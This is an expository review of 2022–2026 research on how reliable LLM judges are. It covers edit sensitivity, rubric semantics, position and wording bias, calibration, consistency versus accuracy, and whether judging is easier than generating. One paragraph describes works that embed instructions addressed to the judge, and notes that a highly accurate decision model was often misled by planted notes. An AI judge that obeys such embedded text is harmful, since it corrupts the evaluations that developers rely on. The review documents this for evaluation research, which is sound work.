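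Most robustness tests make a change that shouldn't matter and check that the verdict stays the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, added the opposite test. For an edit $T$, they define

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \;\text{ when } T \text{ leaves the correct verdict alone,}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \;\text{ when } T \text{ changes it.}$$

A judge that accepts everything has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Neither score limits the other, so we can't tell whether a judge notices errors from its invariance score, even a perfect one.

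The judges had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Suppose a paper says that a method "may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim's scope, and changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" makes it stronger. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. The researchers converted the seven judges' graded scores into verdicts, using a cutoff that kept $S$ at 0.90 or above. At an $S$ of 0.945, $R$ was only 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed the verdict. All seven noticed edits that widened a claim's scope more often than edits that made it stronger.

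The figure of 0.319 depends on the cutoff. A more sensitive cutoff would catch more real changes but also flag more harmless ones, so Chen and colleagues compare judges only at equal levels of invariance.

### Applying the stated criterion

A judge should follow the descriptions in a rubric, whatever numbers label them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested this by reversing the numbers but not the descriptions, so that the number for the best level now labeled the worst. It then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the scale caused at least as much disagreement as running the same judge again, and every judge was affected to some degree.

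Some rubrics don't determine a winner. Suppose answer A passes two criteria, answer B passes only the third, and the rubric doesn't say how much each criterion counts. Either answer could win, depending on the weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that judges without reasoning settle such conflicts by counting criteria. All 577 unsupported verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped went to the answer that passed more criteria, although the test had ruled out that method. If a human rater chose the same winner, the judge would get credit for agreement even though the rubric doesn't justify that choice. Reasoning helps a judge apply a rubric's rules correctly, but it can't supply a missing rule.

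A judge asked only "which answer is better?" has to decide how much each quality of an answer matters. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated what judges perceive in two answers from what they prioritise. In the study, 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. That figure excludes two judges with severe position bias and counts only attribute judgments that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, which probably raises the agreement.

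In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found plan A more insightful. To describe such differences, Cao and colleagues fitted this model to each judge's choices:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(b + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}).$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ records which answer has more of each attribute, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the judge's weights, $b$ is a constant, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. In this example, $b = 0$ and each attribute counts as +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. A judge with a weight of 1.0 on insight and 0.5 on specificity would choose plan A with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. Swapping the weights lowers this to 38%, even though the judge's comparison of the plans on each attribute is unchanged.

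Each judge's fitted weights were nearly the same on different halves of the data, with reliabilities of 0.911 to 0.986, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.609. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy than to correctness. These preferences are stable, so running the same judge again won't reveal them.

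Judges disagree partly because they perceive the responses differently, not only because they have different priorities. When judges picked different winners, their agreement was 91.5% on harmfulness but only 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct. They seem to agree least on some of the attributes that matter most for noticing errors.

A judge's priorities are fairly easy to change. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments but learned new weights for them from labelled examples. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0% and improved all 21 judges. The average gain falls from 5.5 points to 4.0 without one dataset that has obvious differences in style. Reweighting the six most important attributes worked better than naming them in the prompt for three of four judges, and about equally well for the fourth.

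### Stability and measurement error

Random variation can help a generator, but variation in a judge's verdicts on the same work is measurement error. If each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of including a correct one. A novelist may want ten different openings to choose from. But if a judge marks the same work correct six times and incorrect four times, at least four of those verdicts are wrong. Taking the majority verdict helps only if the judge is right more than half the time on that work.

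The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) measured variation in both responses and judging by collecting three sets of responses from each model and judging each set three times. The responses varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the judging, so collecting more responses was a better use of money than repeating the judging. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't completely remove variation in judging. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge still changed about 2.9% of its verdicts on identical input.

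Differences between judges are a separate source of error, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a larger test set doesn't reduce it. In simplified form, with $n$ works and $m$ judges, the variance of an average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{works}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}}{m}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 40 points between works and 3 points between judges. With one judge, 400 works give a standard error of 3.6 points, and 40,000 works still give 3.0.

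To find the effect of order or wording, one has to subtract the judge's random variation. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, report the excess

$$E = \Pr[\text{verdict changes after the edit}] - \Pr[\text{verdict changes on a repeat}].$$

If swapping two answers changes 8% of a judge's verdicts and repeating the same prompt changes 3%, the swap accounts for the extra 5 percentage points. In one test, five LLM judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers were swapped, while all eight decision models changed theirs more often.

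Position bias hasn't disappeared everywhere, though. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed 24% of verdicts from GPT-OSS-120b and 53% from DeepSeek-V3.1. Those models are older, and they couldn't declare a tie. The summaries may also have been closer in quality than the preferred and rejected answers that Lukassen and colleagues used.

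A verdict that changes with the order of the two answers is nearly useless on its own. On JudgeBench, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where order made no difference and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did. Accuracy near 50% is almost automatic for the second group, since exactly one of two opposite verdicts is right, so the useful information is which pairs belong to that group.

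*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested how much a judge's verdicts change when its instructions are reworded. Each of 25 judges assessed 880 human-labelled items under two wordings, which asked, for example, whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". Each judge also received the same instructions again unchanged. The effect of rewording is the agreement between repeats minus the agreement between wordings. When Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the coherence of summaries, agreement was 99.8% between repeats and 79.2% between wordings, so rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 points.

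The average loss was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Once the researchers stopped counting models from the same company as independent evidence, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded the 2-point minimum they had set. Coherence was rated from 1 to 5, which gives a verdict more ways to change. Reducing the scale to high and low cut the loss to 7.4 points. No independent reviewer checked that the paired instructions were equivalent, so part of the loss could reflect real differences in meaning.

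Three Qwen3 models allowed a comparison by size within one family:

| Task | Same verdict under both wordings: 8B | 14B | 32B | Cost of rewording, in points: 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 85.2% | 88.8% | 95.2% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Coherence | 56.0% | 57.6% | 70.4% | – | – | 27.2 |
| Relevance | 87.0% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Preference | 76.9% | 86.9% | 95.4% | – | 5.0 | 2.7 |

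The dashes mark cases where a judge agreed with itself on fewer than 90% of identical repeats. Those judgments already vary so much at random that rewording can't lower agreement much further, so the effect of rewording looks misleadingly small.

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a fourfold increase in model size brought no consistent gain in stability. This is true of the extra disagreement caused by rewording a prompt. But overall agreement between the two wordings rose with each increase in size on all four tasks, because larger models varied less when the same prompt was repeated. Someone who only wants the same verdict on a later run with a slightly different prompt would still do better with the 32B model.

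### Calibration, impartiality and embedded instructions

A judge's confidence depends on how one asks for it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared stated probabilities with results on 490 pairs. In the group where the judge's probability for answer A averaged 0.88, A won 76% of the time. Where it averaged 0.69, A won only 46% of the time. Probabilities read from the verdict tokens were worse, with an average error of 0.27, against 0.12 for stated probabilities. (Decision models, which are specially trained for this, are much better calibrated.) For judges that reason before answering, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes a small linear model that estimates confidence from the judge's internal activations, without retraining the judge.

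Calibration doesn't protect a judge from bias, as Lukassen and colleagues found with decision models. Their tests mostly reversed verdicts that the models were already unsure of, which makes sense because a small shift is enough to move a probability from 0.55 to below 0.5. Calibration on ordinary prompts doesn't show how much an irrelevant cue will shift a model's probabilities.

To test impartiality, Lukassen and colleagues labelled the worse answer with the name of a strong model, such as GPT-5.6, and the better one with that of a weak model, such as Llama-2-7B. They also added notes about the identity of the answer's author, using "software engineer" as a neutral control for the effect of adding any note. Several decision models favoured answers attributed to a famous model or said to be preferred by most people. The 2026 LLM judges were less biased overall. Removing the names doesn't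 guarantee impartiality, because a judge can still favour its own output (self-preference).

Tone had the largest effect on decision models. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. A judge biased against emotional writing will look perfect if only the worse answers are emotional, so a fair test has to apply the tone to the better answer and the worse answer in turn.

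Embedded instructions are a problem because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the work as one sequence of tokens. A sentence in the work that addresses the judge may therefore affect it as an instruction would, and the work's author may have a motive to include one. A good judge treats such a sentence as part of the work it is judging. Accuracy on ordinary works doesn't reliably predict whether a judge will do this. Mercury-Decide was one of the five most accurate decision models on JudgeBench, but it was also the one that Subramanian's planted notes misled most often.

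### Consistent judges can be wrong

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small local judges score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Their scores correlated only weakly with the average score from nine human raters, at 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. LLaMA, the more consistent judge, scored the answers 23 points higher than people did on average, while Qwen scored them 9.5 points higher. On mathematics, LLaMA's correlation with the human scores was 0.026.

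Noise in the human scores can't explain this, because the raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. But both judges are old and small, and all the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so the results are weak evidence about current judges. The distinction still applies to them, because repeating a prompt can reveal random errors but not systematic ones.

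Li and colleagues found the same separation in stronger models. They planted four kinds of error in answers to 2,092 questions and made further versions with polished or padded text. The table gives results on the full set. "Right both ways" means the judge chose the better answer both before and after the change.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Factual errors | Omissions | Padding: right both ways | Order: right both ways | Order: same verdict |
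|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 97% | 86% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 94% | 93% | 85.5% | 90.6% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 91% | 94% | 85.3% | 88.0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 92% | 92% | 82.0% | 86.5% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 81% | 95% | 64.0% | 71.3% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 80% | 94% | 62.0% | 72.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 67% | 95% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 80.9% |

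GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 80.9% of pairs, but that verdict was wrong on about a fifth of all pairs. An ordinary consistency score would count those pairs in the model's favour.

The most accurate judge overall was the least accurate on pairs where one answer omitted something, such as a warning about when a drug is unsafe, while the weakest judge overall was among the best on them. The same reversal appeared in a separate set of 139 harder pairs, although only 30 of these contained omissions. This may be partly because weaker judges prefer longer answers, as the padding results suggest. Deleting a condition usually shortens an answer, so a judge with this preference would get many of these pairs right without noticing the omission.

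Some statistics that seem to measure a judge mainly describe the work being judged. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency in educational testing, on verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5. KR-20 was 0.5223 for those verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same answers, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same.

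*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes testing a judge's consistency first and comparing its judgments with people's only if it passes. This is a sensible way to save human labels, as long as nobody treats consistency as evidence that the judge agrees with people.

### Agreement with humans depends on which humans

The usual evidence that a judge is right is its agreement with human ratings. Narayanan (2026) argues in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that this agreement depends on the raters as well as the judge. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the 1,600 news summaries in the SummEval dataset on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Qwen2.5-32B's scores for these summaries had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, depending on the quality rated, while the same scores had correlations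 of 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap. A weak judge doesn't explain it either, because the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, and going from a 0.5B judge to a 32B one raised the average correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with the crowd near zero.

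The two groups seem to have measured different things. Differences among the 16 systems explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, roughly what chance would produce. The crowd's ratings depended more on the news article. They were statistically reliable but useless for ranking the systems, so correcting for noise among the raters wouldn't have revealed the problem.

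This doesn't prove that the experts were right. They also worked under different conditions, since they could see each other's first-round scores before a second round. The result comes from only one dataset, partly because few datasets publish separate ratings of the same works by two groups. Still, the judge's size clearly affected its agreement with the experts, so the title is a little too strong if it means that the judge doesn't matter.

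Raters may also have learned rules that the written criteria leave out, so a judge can apply the criteria faithfully and still disagree with them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on seven sets of graded ratings, judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Such unwritten rules are one possible reason.

Agreement also depends on the answers being judged. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that saw only surface features of the answers, such as length, and tested it on five public sets of labels. It matched 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match about 50%. RewardBench tried to prevent a preference for length by making sure that the better answers were no longer than the worse ones. This reversed the problem, so choosing the shorter answer was right on 59.7% of pairs.

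## Is judging easier than generating?

Much of the case for LLM judges rests on the idea that judging is easier than generating. If a model can recognise a good answer that it couldn't have written, it can check its own drafts, or even the work of a stronger model. Researchers call this difference in ability the generation-verification gap. Language models often show such a gap, but its size depends on the task, and on some tasks they are worse at judging than at generating.

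### The search argument

The common argument has four steps:

1. To generate a correct work, a model has to search for it among a huge number of possible works.
2. To judge a work, a model only has to check the one in front of it.
3. So judging is an easier task than generating.
4. So a model can judge works that it couldn't have produced.

Factoring is an example of a task where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the prime numbers in order, because the smaller factor is 83. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. With a 600-digit number, an ordinary computer still does the multiplication instantly, but the published factoring methods could take it longer than anyone can wait.

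Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compare the argument that judging is easier than generating to the relation between P and NP in complexity theory. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, and most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. But solutions to NP problems can be checked quickly by definition, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the work that people send to judges can be checked quickly.

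Judging can be harder than generating when acceptable answers are easy to find. For example, a model asked for a true sentence about why the Bronze Age cities of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed can avoid the dispute by writing "Historians disagree about the causes." But a judge that has to decide whether "Drought was the main cause" is true must weigh evidence on a question that specialists haven't settled.

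Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, argues that producing some string from a formal grammar is trivial, but producing one that meets further constraints can be NP-hard. Extra requirements in a prompt, such as a word limit or a banned letter, therefore tend to make judging easier relative to generating, because the judge can check them one at a time.

The second step fails when a work's correctness depends on things outside it. Adding up the length of a round trip through ten cities is easy, but confirming that it is the shortest means ruling out 181,439 others, and no known method does this quickly for every large set of cities. Programs are similarly hard to check because a correct program has to work on every valid input. If a program fails on one input in a million, a thousand random tests have only a 0.1% chance of exposing the bug.

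*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 324 wrong programs from the competition site Codeforces. Each model received the problem and the wrong program, and had to write code that printed an input on which the program failed. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, succeeded on at most 9.3% of the programs, even when it could also see a correct solution. Going by its competition rating, it could solve about 49% of the problems from scratch.

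The comparison overstates the difficulty of judging. Sinha and colleagues chose programs with well-hidden faults and removed those that random inputs could break. A judge also only has to answer "incorrect", without producing a failing input, and the models tested are old. Still, when a fault is well hidden, finding it can take as much search as solving the problem.

Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth may not, because a task that is easy for a computer isn't necessarily easy for a language model. A one-line program can correctly count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but when Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to do this ten times in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, it answered 2 or 3 every time.

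### Discrimination, verification and generation

In the appendix to their 2025 paper, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare the difficulty of three tasks by imagining a perfect solver for each:

| Task | The solver receives | It returns |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | a question, one correct answer and some wrong ones | the correct answer |
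| Verification | a question and one answer | correct or incorrect |
| Generation | a question | a correct answer |

If a perfect solver of one task would let us solve another, the first task is at least as hard as the second. Verifying is therefore at least as hard as discriminating, because we could show a perfect verifier each option and pick the one it accepts. The reverse doesn't hold, because even a perfect discriminator relies on a guarantee that one option is correct. In the bookshop example, where both totals were wrong, it would still have to pick one.

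In practice, a discriminator may be able to pick the right answer without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct option from the options alone. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test on which guessing gets about 10%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gets 50%. The wrong options evidently differ from the right ones in ways unrelated to the question.

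The relation between verification and generation depends on how many answers are correct. When there is only one, generation is at least as hard as verification. If the only correct answer is 280, for example, a perfect generator can verify any proposed answer by producing 280 and comparing the two. Where an answer has several forms, such as 0.5 and ½, the generator must also recognise them as equal. Using a perfect verifier to generate the answer is much less practical, since it would have to try possible answers one by one.

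With many correct answers, a perfect generator is no longer enough, because an answer that differs from its own may also be correct. Meanwhile, generation by trial and error gets easier. If $S$ is the set of all possible answers and $A$ is the set of correct ones, someone who draws answers at random and shows each to a perfect verifier needs, on average,

$$\frac{|S|}{|A|}$$

attempts. That is 1,000 attempts if one answer in 1,000 is correct. A language model doesn't draw uniformly, so what matters for it is its own success rate. A model that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, provided that the verifier never accepts a wrong one.

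Chandak and colleagues compare a question with many correct answers to a bigger dartboard, which is easier to hit but whose exact edge may be hard to trace. For example, it is trivial to write two programs that behave differently, such as one that prints 1 and one that prints 2. But Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no algorithm can tell, for every possible pair of programs, whether they behave differently. Judging can still be easy when there are many correct answers. There are infinitely many odd numbers, but checking whether a number is odd only requires looking at its last digit.

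Chandak and colleagues also measured all three abilities in Qwen models of various sizes, on MMLU-Pro and on difficult mathematics problems. Discrimination was by far the easiest. Verification and generation scores were close, though the smaller models were somewhat worse at verification. But to pass a verification question, a model had to judge every option separately and get all of them right. A judge that is right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of ten-option questions, if its errors were independent. The verification scores therefore understate how well these models check a single answer.

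### Sampling and calculating probabilities

Two results from the 1990s show that neither judging nor generating is always easier, even in a much simpler setting. In 1994, Michael Kearns and colleagues distinguished between learning a generator, which produces samples from a probability distribution, and learning an evaluator, which calculates the probability of any given outcome. With unlimited computing time, one can build either from the other. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, explains what happens when time is limited.

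Kearns and colleagues used circuits that combine random bits with OR gates. Suppose a circuit takes three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs "$a$ or $b$" and "$b$ or $c$". Producing a sample takes three flips. To find the probability that both outputs are 1, one can check all eight combinations and count the five that work, which gives 5/8. With 300 flips there are $2^{300}$ combinations, too many to check. Kearns and colleagues proved that no efficient evaluator exists for circuits of this kind in general, given a standard assumption about how hard counting is. A learner can still find a generator for them efficiently.

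Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, published two years later, constructed the opposite case, in which anyone can calculate an outcome's probability from public information, but producing new samples would require breaking a cryptographic function. Digital signatures are similar in that anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can make one.

Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, proved that if some class of concepts is hard to learn to recognise, then another class, possibly a richer one, is hard to learn to generate from. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, constructed a class that an algorithm can efficiently learn to classify from labelled examples, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to sample from when given only valid examples. Their proof assumes that a certain type of digital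 signature is secure.

These results disprove the claim that checking is always easier, but they don't show whether it is easier for LLM judges. A language model can efficiently generate text and compute the probability it assigns to that text, which is the product of the next-token probabilities. But this probability doesn't measure correctness, since a model may assign a very high probability to a common misconception and a very low one to a correct but unusual proof.

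### Producing one valid answer or all of them

Kalai and colleagues argue that generating valid text is harder than classifying it, because a generator implicitly has to decide whether each possible text is valid. They prove a version of this for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The classification task is an even mix of valid texts and random errors, and the model counts as accepting a text if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

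$$\text{err}_{\text{gen}} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{gen}}$ is the share of generated texts that are errors, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of texts that the model misclassifies, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which should be small for a base model.

Each person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model misclassifies 20% of statements about birthdays and $\delta$ is 0.01, at least 38.7% of the birthdays it generates will be wrong. Part of the difference arises because a guess is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost always on a date. The random errors in the classification task may also be easier to spot than the mistakes a judge normally sees.

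The theorem depends on the model imitating the full range of its training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model makes no errors if it always answers "I don't know", but it would be useless for telling true birthdays from false ones.

Without this demand for range, generation can be the easier task. Tewari describes a model of language learning by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which a learner sees examples from an unknown infinite set of strings and must eventually produce only new strings that belong to the set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can do this whenever the set comes from a known, countable collection. For most collections of interest, however, the learner cannot work out which set it is, which would let it judge any string. It can still generate because it can stay within a part of the set that it is sure of.

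At the other extreme, a task may call for every acceptable answer, as when a model writes an answer key. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 models on lists of 15 words and simple rules, such as "contains a double letter". From the 3B model to the 72B model, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging words one at a time, and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing all the words that fit. When the same models had to write the rule as a short program instead, F1 was about 0.99, so they could express the rule correctly but couldn't reliably apply it to the whole list in one go.

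Reasoning fixed this problem, cutting GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.259 to 0.008. It helped less when models wrote test suites for programs, where there is no simple rule to restate. There, reasoning reduced the gap for Claude Opus from 0.274 to 0.096 but didn't reduce it for GPT-5.1. Without reasoning, models that judged programs with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90 wrote test suites that passed only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the models added requirements that weren't in the task. Writing criteria for a judge is also a generation task, so a model that judges well may still write poor criteria.

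### How Saunders and colleagues measured the gaps in 2022

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to compare judging with generating in language models. They trained the same models to answer a question, to say whether an answer had flaws, and to write a critique that named a flaw. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, the summary described the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that it should mention Minecraft, the video game in which the story is set.

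To put the three abilities on one scale, the researchers measured the quality of the answers that each one led to:

- **Generation:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination:** the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it considers less likely to have flaws.
- **Critique:** the quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, people rate how serious the flaws are, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

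One measure of quality was how often the chosen answer beat a single answer from the same model. Even a perfect choice between two answers scores only 75%, because half the time the better answer is the one the model would have given anyway, which counts as half a win.

Discrimination and critique both gave better results than generation alone, except on tasks that a model couldn't do at all. On summaries, discrimination also beat critique, and the difference didn't shrink in more capable models. The models seemed to detect some flaws that they couldn't describe. Critique did better than discrimination on six-digit addition and on RACE, a reading test. This may be partly because the critiques had outside help, from people or from a program with access to the correct answers.

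A positive gap between discrimination and generation shows that a judge is useful, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the judge is. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time. Two independent attempts are both right 36% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. A judge that picks the right answer in 60% of those mixed pairs, where chance would give 50%, still raises the success rate from 60% to 64.8%.

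One limitation Saunders and colleagues list is that evaluation isn't always easier than generation. For instance, judging a plan to solve climate change may raise economic questions whose answers depend on the effects of climate change.

### Models that could answer but not judge

Two papers on the "generative AI paradox" provide opposing evidence. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models can learn to produce expert-like work without understanding it as well as a person who produced it would. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and logical inference. On ten of the 13, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people did but was worse than people at picking the correct answer from a set of options. Both models showed this pattern on seven.

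Subtle errors made the difference larger. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the alternatives were obviously wrong but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed accurate.

This compares models with people, so it doesn't show that the models were worse at judging than at generating. Suppose people score 85% at writing answers and 95% at choosing them, while a model scores 90% and 92%. That result would support the paradox because the model beats people at writing but not at choosing, even though it chooses better than it writes. In the image tests, accuracy was higher for choosing than for generating, and different models did the two jobs.

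*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared answering with judging within each model. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 answered 905 trivia questions, then judged other models' answers to the same questions without a reference answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the counts for questions that the judge itself had answered correctly.

| Judge | Own answers correct | Verdicts correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
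|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 86% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 91% | 16% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better at answering than at judging, mainly because they were bad at judging answers from Vicuna-13b, a weak open model. They judged answers from the stronger models about as accurately as they answered the questions themselves.

The last two columns are more troubling. PaLM-2 accepted 84% of the wrong answers, even though these trivia questions were chosen to have a single answer. A judge that knew that answer could have compared it with the one it was given and made almost no mistakes, but these models evidently didn't do so unprompted. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 judged mathematics much better when it first solved the problem separately and then used its solution as a reference.

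Judges also accepted many correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves: 73% for GPT-3.5, 78% for GPT-4 and 89% for PaLM-2. Oh and colleagues take this as a sign that the verdicts don't reflect what the models know. That seems right for PaLM-2, which accepted nearly everything. But GPT-4 rejected most wrong answers, at least on questions it could answer, so it may have recognised some facts it couldn't recall. There were only 45 such cases for GPT-4, and all of these models are now very old.

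### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

Recent work gives much better evidence that models can recognise facts that they can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap:

| Gap | What is easier | Objectively measurable? | Traceable to specific training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | recognising a fact than recalling it | yes | yes |
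| Computational | checking a solution than finding it | yes | hardly |
| Aesthetic | recognising fine work than making it | no | hardly |

Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap using invented facts, to control how often a model had seen each one. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They made 25 facts in each of six categories, including politics, medicine and science, and wrote ten training sentences for each fact. They then trained a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters.

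The tests required a model to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in training. Generation accuracy is the probability of naming the correct answer. Verification accuracy is the balanced accuracy on the other two questions, so guessing scores 50%.

In all eight models, verification developed before generation. For a time, the models could verify facts well above chance but could name almost none of them. More training usually closed the gap, though never in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only the loss wouldn't have noticed the gap.

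Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' accuracy at generating the original facts collapsed, while their accuracy at verifying them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level. Verification held up best in larger models and in those trained longer on the original facts.

In the third experiment, the models trained on new sentences that gave a different cure for the same disease. They soon named only the new cure, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new cure and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It probably arises because the new sentences include no statement that the old answer is wrong, and real updates often don't either. In this case the model is a better generator than judge, since it gives the current answer but accepts the outdated one when someone else proposes it.

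To see whether the same patterns appear in commercial models, the researchers tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on stock market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on the widely reported stock prices and worst on the lottery numbers, and they generally did better on recent events than on older ones. They could verify a range of events between these extremes much better than they could recall them.

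For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, for a verification accuracy of 84%. Much of the gap between 50% and 84% comes from guessing, since a model that knew half the scores and guessed at random on the rest would verify with 75% accuracy. The results on invented facts are stronger evidence that judging is easier, because guessing can't explain verification well above chance when generation is close to zero.

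More reasoning didn't close the factual gap, although it did close the gap Chen and colleagues found on word lists. This makes sense because a model can work out which words contain a double letter but can't work out a basketball score. Smaller versions of the commercial models had wider gaps, and they had lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones.

These models also showed traces of the multi-verse state. Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly music chart, in a given week. The models wrongly accepted the song that had held that position the week before or after more often than they accepted another top-ten song. A judge that checks whether an answer is current should therefore have the current fact in its prompt.

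## Does a model that answers well also judge well?

Developers often choose a judge based on its question-answering scores. Models that answer better may also judge better, or a given model may judge more accurately on the questions it can answer itself.

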